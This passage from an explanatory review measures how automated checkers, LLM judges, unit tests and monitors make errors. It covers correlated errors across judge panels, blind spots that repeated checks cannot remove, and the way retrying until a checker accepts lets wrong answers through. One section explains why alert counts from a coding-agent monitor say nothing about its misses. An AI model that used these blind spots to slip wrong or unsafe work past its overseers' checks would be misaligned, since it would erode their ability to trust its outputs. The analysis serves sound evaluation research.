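Most exceptions to this pattern make sense given what the checker tests. The accounting program in *FinVerBench* never raised a false alarm, because it tested only relationships that hold exactly in clean statements, such as assets equalling liabilities plus equity. It caught every error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of arithmetic errors and 14.2% of errors in year-over-year comparisons. The size of an error made almost no difference, because the program detected any deviation in a figure covered by one of its 15 rules and could miss errors of more than 20% in figures that no rule covered.

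Unit tests have the same limitation. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, an automated attacker looked for patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Tests can also reject correct code, depending on who writes them. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct patch.

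In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) tested checkers by fuzzing, which means feeding a program awkward inputs to expose its faults. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for arithmetic answers, structured commands to software tools and short Python functions, then generated outputs that might slip past them. The checkers accepted 83%, 87% and 56% of the wrong outputs, respectively. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates aren't estimates for checkers in general, but they show that short, realistic coding mistakes can make a checker accept many wrong outputs.

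The faulty arithmetic checker accepted the first number anywhere in a response. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its false-accept rate from 83% to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance removed the remaining false accepts. The code checker accepted programs that merely printed the expected text. Closing that loophole cut α from 55% to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero on the generated cases.

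Ray also tested existing software. Math-verify, an open-source library for checking mathematical answers, accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs and rejected none of 40 correct ones. All ten false accepts had the right value somewhere in the text but no marked final answer. Ray's format counts these as wrong, though another user might accept them. A stricter program accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 outputs, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool, which validates structured data, accepted none of 80 faulty commands, but it couldn't read any of them, so its α of zero isn't evidence that it can detect faults.

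### Fifteen models check one another

Each rate in the table applies to one checker and one set of outputs. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested what affects these rates by having 15 language models check one another's work. Fourteen were open models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems in logical and scientific reasoning.

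Every model attempted every problem 64 times. A program compared the final answers with the key, and a language model helped catch correct answers that the program missed. A problem's difficulty was the average success rate of all 15 models.

Zhou and colleagues drew eight attempts from each set of 64, four correct and four wrong where possible, and gave them to all 15 models to verify. Each verifier received the problem and the solution but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect". To compare generators fairly, they calculated β only on problems that every model solved at least once, and 1 − α only on problems that every model got wrong at least once.

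Difficulty mainly affected β. Verifiers recognized correct solutions far more reliably on easy problems, while α showed no consistent trend. Gupta and Joshi cite the same study as finding that verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. In their written reasoning, the verifiers tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results. This may explain the effect, since on hard problems they often rejected a correct solution because their own was wrong. Among the false rejects on hard problems, 39.1% contained a mistake of this kind.

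The generator's ability mainly affected α. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3 32B, which is the rise in α from 32% to 83% mentioned earlier. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution looks correct.

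The effect on accuracy is large. Suppose β is 0.95 for both generators, and the weaker one is right 50% of the time and the stronger one 90%. With those values of α, checking raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 50% to 75% for the weaker generator and from 90% to 91% for the stronger one.

Part of the rise in α could come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a correct solution gets marked as an error, and accepting it counts as a false accept. Strong models make fewer real errors, so these cases would make up a larger share of their apparent errors. I doubt this accounts for a 51-point jump, particularly since the researchers found fewer surface errors in the stronger models' solutions, but ruling out any contribution would require rechecking the keys.

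Better problem-solvers were usually better verifiers. Zhou and colleagues measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of β and 1 − α, which is 50% when *J* is zero. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with the verifier's own success rate. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10% to 30% of the time, it levelled off at about 65%, a *J* of 0.3. On hard reasoning problems, verifiers did worse than chance, and greater ability didn't help. On easy problems, balanced accuracy rose most among verifiers that could already solve about 90% of them.

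On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma 2 9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap was only 2.5 points. So a smaller generator with a good verifier may come close to a larger generator with the same verifier. Replacing GPT-4o with the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B made little difference on very easy problems, on very hard ones or with strong generators, but only because neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points in those conditions.

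### Do newer judges do better?

By late 2026, the models in this experiment were small or dated, but Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of it with reasoning models and with a much larger open model, Qwen3-235B. Correct solutions were still easier to recognize on easy problems, and strong generators' errors were still harder to catch. With longer reasoning, however, error detection no longer varied with problem difficulty in the same way.

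More recent studies have tested newer judges, but have not paired every judge with generators of different strengths. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a response met one particular requirement in a user's instructions. They first had four models judge all the requirements for a response together, and kept only those on which the models disagreed. The four models then judged each remaining requirement separately, and the cases on which they now agreed became the easy set. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the arguments in the other cases, and those on which both agreed became the hard set.

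GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as a judge, had a balanced accuracy of 84% on the easy set and 56% on the hard one, so its *J* fell from 0.69 to 0.12. Of the 12 judges tested on the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest at just under 56%, GPT-5.1 reached 72% and Gemini 3 Pro reached 83%. Release date is evidently a poor guide to a judge's accuracy, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much newer than GPT-4o but did no better.

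The top score was 85%, from o3, which had helped to set the labels. People agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 items, so scores in the mid-80s may be about as high as this test can measure. The hard set also contains only cases that other models had disagreed on, so we should expect a judge to do better on ordinary traffic.

Mahmoud and colleagues' results are more encouraging. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on about 93% of criteria, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed on about 92%. However, they used only one generator for the comparison, the fairly weak Qwen2.5-7B. If Zhou and colleagues' finding about generators also holds for rubrics, both judges would miss more errors when checking a stronger model.

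### Checkers in use

Companies that run checkers on live traffic have more trouble measuring error rates, because nobody has labelled the traffic. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor reportedly raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over tens of millions of runs. Even if every alert was false, the false-alarm rate at that severity was below about one in 10,000 runs.

The same counts give no information about misses. If bad runs are rare, a monitor that catches 90% of them and one that catches 10% could produce almost the same number of alerts. To estimate α, reviewers would have to examine a very large random sample of the runs that raised no alert. Alternatively, staff could plant bad behavior and see how much of it the monitor catches. OpenAI's staff set off many of the alerts on purpose, but calculating a catch rate also requires the number of attempts that raised no alert. Even then, the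 rate would apply only to the kinds of misbehavior that staff thought of.

A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on the harmless traffic used to measure it, as with the text guards described earlier, so a company could truthfully publish very different rates for the same monitor.

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers who train models with a checker report its version and settings, both error rates (or *J* with an interval) on the trained model's own outputs, the share of invalid verdicts, and the results of adversarial tests. The same list would serve for deployed checkers. According to the survey, papers that propose a stronger verifier rarely report how often it accepts wrong answers. *TinyV*, for example, introduces a small model to recover correct answers that rules had rejected, but doesn't report that model's own false-accept rate.

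## What happens when several checks are combined?

Many learned checkers accept too many wrong outputs to be relied on alone, so developers often combine several checks. They may ask the same model for a verdict five times, poll a panel of different models, or check every stage of a long task. If the checks err independently, a few mediocre ones together can match an excellent one. In practice, they tend to miss the same errors, which removes much of the expected gain.

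### The arithmetic for independent errors

Suppose five checkers each accept 30% of wrong outputs (α) and 95% of correct ones (β). The strictest way to combine them is in series, where an output passes only if all five accept it. If their errors are independent, a wrong output passes with probability α⁵, or 0.24%, and a correct one with probability β⁵, or 77%. For *k* checks, the rates are αᵏ and βᵏ. Each acceptance multiplies the odds that the output is correct by β/α, so if half of the outputs are correct before checking, 99.7% of those that pass all five checks are correct. However, the series also rejects almost a quarter of the correct outputs.

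The most lenient way to combine checks is in parallel, where an answer passes if any one check accepts it. Huang and colleagues combined rules and a language model this way. A majority vote is stricter, but more lenient than requiring every check to accept.

| Rule for passing | Wrong outputs that pass | Correct outputs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts (no others used) | α = 30% | β = 95% |
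| All five accept (series) | α⁵ = 0.24% | β⁵ = 77% |
| At least three of five accept | 16% | 99.9% |
| At least one of five accepts (parallel) | 1 − (1 − α)⁵ = 83% | 1 − (1 − β)⁵ ≈ 100% |

Monitors are in series when any one of them can block an action, because the action goes ahead only if it passes them all. Five monitors that each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions would together block 4.9% of them, if the false alarms are independent.

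All of these figures depend on the strong assumption that, among the wrong outputs and separately among the correct ones, knowing one checker's verdict does not help predict another's.

A pipeline needs a different formula because each check covers a different piece of work. Suppose a task has ten stages, a model gets each stage right 90% of the time, and the same checker screens the output of every stage. By Bayes' rule, 3.4% of the accepted outputs at each stage are wrong. The chance that all ten are right is 0.966¹⁰, or 71%, so about 29% of runs contain an error. To reduce that to 5%, the error rate among accepted outputs at each stage would have to fall to about 0.5%.

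This calculation assumes that errors at different stages are independent and that no later stage repairs an earlier one. If errors cluster in the same difficult runs, fewer runs contain an error, and the share falls to 3.4% if all the errors occur in the same runs. If no two errors ever occur in the same run, the share is 34%. Although clustering reduces the number of bad pipeline runs, it makes a series of checks on a single output much weaker.

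### Why repeated checks help less than expected

Consider two checkers that both accept 30% of wrong outputs. The first has a 30% chance of accepting any wrong output, independently each time it checks. The second always accepts the same 30% of wrong outputs and rejects the rest. A single round of testing would not distinguish them. But if an output must pass all five rounds of checking, the first checker lets through 0.24% of wrong outputs, while the second still lets through 30%.

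Real checkers are probably somewhere between these extremes, and Han gives a simple model of what happens there. Every wrong output has its own α, which may be low for an obvious slip and high for a subtle one. Repeated verdicts on the same output are independent once we know that output's α, so it passes *k* checks with probability αᵏ. A wrong output picked at random therefore passes with a probability equal to the average of αᵏ over all wrong outputs. If the checker never rejects a correct answer,

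survivor accuracy = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × average of αᵏ)

The average of αᵏ is always at least as large as the *k*th power of the average α, and it is larger whenever α varies and there is more than one check. How much larger depends on the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong output:

ρ = variance of α / [average α × (1 − average α)]

This is 0 for the dice-rolling checker and 1 for the consistent one.

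In Han's main example, half the answers are correct, the average α is 0.3, ρ is also 0.3, and the values of α follow a beta distribution. The first check accepts 30% of the wrong answers, and those tend to be the ones with a high α. The second check therefore accepts 51% of the wrong answers that reach it, the third 62.3%, the fourth 69.4% and the fifth 74.2%. Multiplying these five rates gives 4.9%, the share of wrong answers that pass every check. Since half the answers were correct to begin with, 4.9 wrong answers remain for every 100 correct ones, and 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong.

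| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, if errors are independent | Accepted answers that are wrong, in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

With independent errors, each extra check removes 70% of the remaining wrong answers, so five checks would leave 0.24% of them. In Han's model, anyone who tested the checker once and extrapolated this way would underestimate the failure rate after five checks by a factor of 20. Reaching 0.24% in this model takes about 37 checks, and removing about two thirds of the remaining wrong answers eventually requires doubling the number of checks.

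### Blind spots set a ceiling

Repeating a check won't catch an error that the checker accepts every time. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong, and 10% of the wrong ones contain such an error. Those 5 answers will pass any number of checks, so at best 50 of the 55 accepted answers will be correct, or 91%.

More generally, repeated checks can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most one over the share of errors that are blind spots, here a factor of ten. If 90% of a model's answers were correct before checking, the ceiling would be 98.9%. If only 10% were correct, the ceiling would be 53%, so almost half of the approved answers would still be wrong, however many times the checker had approved them.

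Blind spots may be especially large when a model checks its own work. Han cites an experiment by Ken Tsui in which 14 open models let through an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own answers but caught the same errors when these came from outside. That figure is an average α, so we can't tell from it how many errors would pass every time.

### More checks can make accuracy fall

Han's first example assumes that the checker accepts every correct answer. In another example, α is the same, but β, the chance of accepting a correct answer, also varies from answer to answer and averages 67%. The accuracy of the surviving answers rises from 69% after one check to 78.7% after five, then falls to no more than 69% after fifteen and 62% after twenty.

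A further check raises accuracy only if it accepts a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones. The fifth check still does, accepting 75.0% of the correct answers and 74.2% of the wrong ones. The sixth lowers accuracy because it accepts 76.5% of the remaining correct answers and 77.7% of the remaining wrong ones, which by now are mostly errors that this checker tends to accept. Only 18% of the correct answers have survived to that point.

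The turning point depends on how likely the checker is to accept each correct answer. If it accepted every correct answer with the same 95% chance, accuracy would keep rising until about the 31st check. Few developers would run that many, so the reversal is mainly a risk for checkers that often reject correct answers.

All of these results come from theory and simulation. Han generated sets of 4,000 artificial items with a known correlation and confirmed that the method recovered it. From eight verdicts per item, the fitted model predicted a survivor accuracy of 95.4% after five checks, and the true value was 95.3%. But the test data followed the model's assumptions, and Han had not yet measured ρ for a real checker on a real model's errors. The general direction of the results holds whenever α varies, but the value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and a real checker could be much better or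 much worse.

### Measuring the overlap

Two verdicts on each item are enough to estimate ρ. A developer collects wrong outputs from the model and runs the checker on each one twice, with enough randomness in its sampling for the verdicts to vary. Suppose the checker accepts 30% of 1,000 wrong outputs in each round. If the verdicts were independent, it would accept about 90 of them both times. If it accepts 153 both times, the estimate of ρ is (0.153 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7), or 0.3. In Han's simulation with a true ρ of 0.30, the estimate from two verdicts was 0.274.

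The ceiling is much harder to estimate because it depends on whether some errors pass every time or only nearly every time. An error that the checker accepts 97% of the time has an 86% chance of passing five checks in a row, so it usually looks like a blind spot. Its chance of passing 50 in a row is only 22%. Han simulated two checkers, one that always accepted 10% of errors and another that accepted the same errors 97% of the time. Their ceilings were 91% and 100%, but their results were almost indistinguishable with five verdicts per item and clearly different with 50.

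Han suggests using these estimates to decide which checks to add. When ρ is small, more checks of the same kind raise accuracy cheaply, but when it is large, the money is better spent on a different kind.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Panels of different models should do better than one model asked repeatedly, because different companies train them on different data. Kohli tested this with the nine judges mentioned earlier, on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the better of two explanations. The correct answer is the one most of 100 people chose. Kohli also used RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses and the right choice is fixed in advance.

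The nine judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors, which averaged 0.391 on MNLI. A formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of effective votes, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

With nine judges, this comes to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Five judges give 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number with the same average correlation would give only 2.6.

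| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Predicted panel accuracy with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On three of the four datasets, the best judge beat its panel, and on MNLI the two performed almost equally well. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. This is why even the panel's unanimous answers were right only 90.9% of the time. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the labels made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated, and the number of effective votes fell to 1.94.

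Ambiguous items account for some of the unanimous errors but not for most of the correlation. A judge that sides with a large minority of people on such an item arguably hasn't made an error, and on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the official answer. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and it had the fewest of all on RewardBench. Kohli also predicted the panel's accuracy separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement, and this shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI.

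Human panels did better in Kohli's comparison, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. The estimate is based on drawing ten labels per item from the pool of 100 and treating the people as interchangeable. It also favors people because the answer key is their own majority opinion. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as the correct answer.

### Do other models share errors too?

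Nine judges are a small sample, but much larger comparisons have also found correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

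Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

The comparison with random picking probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and two quite different models may choose the same one. Mistakes in the answer key can also inflate the apparent overlap between accurate models, just as they can inflate α. The cause hardly matters to someone who relies on a panel, though, because the panel is wrong either way.

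*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. The measure subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides the result by its largest possible value. It gives 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would and 1 for perfect agreement. It also takes account of which wrong answer each model prefers and how confident the model is.

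This similarity affects verdicts as well as answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from a range of other models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after correcting for those models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the key for others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge marked an error as correct whenever it had made the same one.

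Forecasting gives an even more extreme result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula for effective votes, three such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to earlier research cited in the paper.

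### Independent programmers make the same mistakes

Software engineers had the same hope for human programmers in the 1970s and 1980s. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, three or five fairly reliable programs make one extremely reliable system. Engineers considered the idea for aircraft, railway signals and nuclear reactors.

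Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. They then ran all 27 versions on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

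Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same tests, so the shared failures weren't due to one group of students having had the same teachers.

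About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. Several programmers did this by measuring the angle at one of the points, and more than one remembered that the angle could be 0 degrees but forgot that it could be 180. Knight and Leveson had tested programs for one small task, and they concluded that an N-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its programs failed independently, not that N-version programming is useless.

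Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this should happen even if the programmers never speak to one another. Let θ be the share of all possible programmers whose version would fail on a given input. Two versions chosen at random both fail on that input with probability θ². The chance that they fail together on a random input is the average of θ², and

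average of θ² = (average θ)² + variance of θ

Independence would give only the first term. The versions therefore fail independently only if every input that comes up in use is equally difficult. Otherwise, they fail together more often than independent versions would.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another, 60%. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, only because they share the same condition. Han's model uses the same mathematics, with wrong answers instead of inputs and α instead of θ.

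Small variations in difficulty between inputs can matter a lot when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions lowers that rate by a factor of about 100, while the independence formula predicts a factor of more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 versions, compared with the five that the formula predicts. In other examples, more than half of all programmers get certain inputs wrong, so a larger panel is more likely to fail on them. In one such case, the best number of versions is seven. Eckhardt and Lee guessed these distributions of difficulty because nobody had measured one.

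Their proof assumes that all versions come from the same population of programmers. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) considers teams that deliberately use different methods, so an input that is hard for one team may be easy for another. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance, which can be negative. In the coin example, suppose instead that one coin lands tails 40% of the time under the first condition and 60% under the second, and the other coin does the reverse. Both land tails 24% of the time, which is less often than if they were independent.

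So shared failures aren't inevitable, but an engineer can't use the theory to predict how much diversity a particular method will bring. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the necessary quantities are difficult to estimate, even in the simpler model with one population of programmers.

### Which remedies help?

Choosing judges from different model families did very little to reduce correlated errors in Kohli's data. On MNLI, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different ones. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini (0.60). The least correlated pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, had a correlation of 0.16. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93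 effective votes, fewer than before. The range from 0.16 to 0.60 suggests that it is worth measuring how correlated each pair's errors are on the task at hand instead of assuming that judges from different companies make different mistakes.

A stronger checker can help even if its errors aren't especially different. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small Qwen model answer 200 hard mathematics problems and gave the answers to several OpenAI models to check. GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 accepted only 5%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. In the design they studied, every rejected answer goes to an expensive model, so these false rejections cancel part of the saving from using a small model.

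There is a better theoretical case for adding tools such as unit tests, calculators and proof checkers, because they check answers in a completely different way. A tool doesn't need to be very good overall to help, as long as it catches errors the other checker misses. In the example where 10% of errors are blind spots and the ceiling is 91%, a test that caught half of those blind spots would raise the ceiling to 95%, while another hundred verdicts from the original checker wouldn't raise it. A test can still miss the same errors as a judge, especially if a language model wrote the test.

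Rajput and colleagues compared two remedies in a simulation. A simple program, the student, sorts inputs into ten classes, and a checker either accepts each answer or replaces it with the correct one. The student then trains on the replacements. The checker accepts any answer in its blind region, which covers 70% of the inputs. Over eight rounds, the share of delivered answers that were wrong fell from 33% to 25%, where it levelled off.

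When four checkers had independent blind regions and any one of them could reject an answer, the final error was 14%. Auditing a random 40% of items against the true answers instead, and adding the errors to the training data, lowered the final error only to 22%. At the start, only about a third of the outputs were errors that the checker had accepted, so most audits found nothing new. The four checkers look like the better remedy, but the simulation assumes that their blind regions are independent, and Kohli's results suggest that independence is the hardest part to achieve with real models.

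Random audits are more useful for finding out how well the checks work. In a separate run with real models, Rajput and colleagues used the checker's own verdicts to estimate the error in the delivered answers. The estimate stayed near 3%, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. Comparing even 50 random answers with the correct ones would almost certainly have revealed the gap, but collecting more verdicts from the same checker would not have.

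The last option is to keep the same judges but combine their votes differently. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without labels. On MNLI it did slightly worse than a plain majority vote, 70.7% against 72.0%. Such methods can overestimate the reliability of judges that make the same mistakes. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy added at most 0.2 points on any dataset.

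Kohli also tried using the correlations to give less weight to judges that duplicate others. On RewardBench, this raised the panel's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, closing about a fifth of the gap to the accuracy predicted for independent judges. On AlphaNLI, it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli cites, but did not test, another method that models the causes judges have in common and reportedly reduces error by up to 25%.

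The formula for effective votes describes a panel in which every vote counts equally, so it is not enough to support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. On SNLI, following only the best judge and ignoring the other eight would have closed almost half of the gap. Finding the best judge takes labelled examples, but so does weighting judges by accuracy, and following the best judge alone worked better on three of the four datasets.

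## What happens when a model retries or trains until the checker accepts?

When a checker rejects an answer, the model often tries again. A coding agent whose program fails its tests may keep writing new programs until one passes. Training changes the model itself so that its answers pass more often. In both cases, false accepts matter more than they do on a fixed set of outputs. When the model retries, a wrong answer that passes ends the search just as a correct one does.

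### More tries, same accuracy

Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time, and its checker accepts 95% of correct answers (β) and 30% of wrong ones (α). In 100 first attempts, the checker accepts 19 correct answers and 24 wrong ones, and rejects the other 57. If the model tries again after each rejection, every attempt has the same chances as the first. Survivor accuracy, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore 19 out of 43, or 44%, however many retries the model gets.

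Retrying does raise the chance that some answer passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, separates the two effects in one formula:

chance of delivering a correct answer within *N* tries = survivor accuracy × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

Here *s* is the chance that the checker accepts any one attempt, which is 43% in the example.

| Tries allowed | Correct answer delivered | Wrong answer delivered | Nothing delivered |
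|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 24% | 57% |
| 2 | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| 5 | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| 10 | 44% | 56% | 0.4% |

With ten tries instead of one, the model returns more than twice as many correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Once an answer has passed, further attempts can't make it more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming tasks, stopping at the first answer that passed saved 5% to 25% of the sampling budget with almost no loss of success.

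False rejects do more harm when the model can't try again. A coding agent in Iyengar's data fixed 32.5% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. Filtering its patches through a language-model checker lowered that to 25.1%, because the checker rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second try.

Optimism about retrying is often based on coverage, the chance that at least one attempt is correct. A small Llama model reached 98% coverage with thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition problems. But the correct attempt still has to be selected, and accuracy stayed near 43% when the model's most common answer to each problem was used.

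### Why late passes are wrong more often

The accuracy of accepted answers stays constant across attempts at any one task, but it differs between tasks. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones. A model works on 50 easy tasks, which it solves 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which it solves 5% of the time. On the first attempt, 58 answers pass, and 18% of them are wrong. This leaves 4 easy tasks and 38 hard ones to retry, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 57% on the second attempt and 76% on the third.

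Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in real code. They used the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as checkers, and treated the results of much larger test suites for the same tasks as the truth. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models, which included GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 family, date from 2024 or earlier.

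The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the extended tests. Most of the difference between models came from tasks with poor tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list, and a faulty program that converted every number to an integer passed because the original tests contained only integers.

These results show a limit on how accurate a weak model can become by retrying. If 88% of its passing programs are correct, it can't match a stronger model that is right 90% of the time on the first try, however many attempts it makes. Several of the models could not have matched the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt by retrying.

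Iyengar reports what looks like the opposite result on HumanEval, where α, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But Stroebl and colleagues report a different measure, the share of passing programs that are wrong. Suppose the weaker model gets 10% of its programs right and the stronger one 85%. With those values of α, 12% of the weaker model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the stronger one's. The stronger model's share is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though each is more likely to pass.

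### When to stop trying

A program with a hidden bug may do more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty *c* for each wrong program that passed, and counted giving up as zero. Another try is worthwhile only if more than *c*/(1 + *c*) of the programs that pass on that try are correct. When *c* is 4, that threshold is 80%. In the example with easy and hard tasks, 82% of the programs that pass on the first try are correct, but only 43% of those that pass on the second, so the model should stop after one try.

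The best number of tries at a penalty of 4 was five or fewer for the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison, even with free computing. Across the experiments, it was often below ten. If the penalty is high enough, the best number is zero, because even the first try does more harm than good on average.

With more tries, the share of wrong passes rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B, but for Code Llama it rose slowly and more tries were worthwhile. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Current models solve nearly all such short exercises, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the same reasoning applies to any task that a model often fails and whose tests miss some of its errors.

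### Raising the threshold

All of this assumes a fixed acceptance rule. If the checker gives scores, a developer can raise the threshold and let the model make more attempts. Each threshold has its own α and β, and plotting β against α for all thresholds gives the checker's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the checker accepts nothing and both rates are 0, to the top right, where it accepts everything and both are 1.

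Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, proved that this curve and the base rate *p* completely determine what retrying achieves on a given question. The average number of tries is 1/(*p*β + (1 − *p*)α), and the accuracy is the survivor accuracy at the chosen threshold. As the threshold rises, α and β usually both approach zero, and what matters is the ratio between them, which is the slope *m* of the curve where it leaves the bottom-left corner:

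highest accuracy from heavy retrying = *mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*)

Consider two checkers that, at a loose threshold, both accept 30% of wrong answers (α = 0.30) and 95% of correct ones (β = 0.95). If the model is right 20% of the time, retrying until either checker accepts gives 44% accuracy after an average of 2.3 tries. Suppose the developer then raises the threshold. The first checker's α and β fall in proportion, so accuracy stays at 44% however long the model keeps trying. The second checker still accepts half of the correct answers when it accepts only 1% of wrong ones, which gives 93% accuracy after an average of about nine tries.

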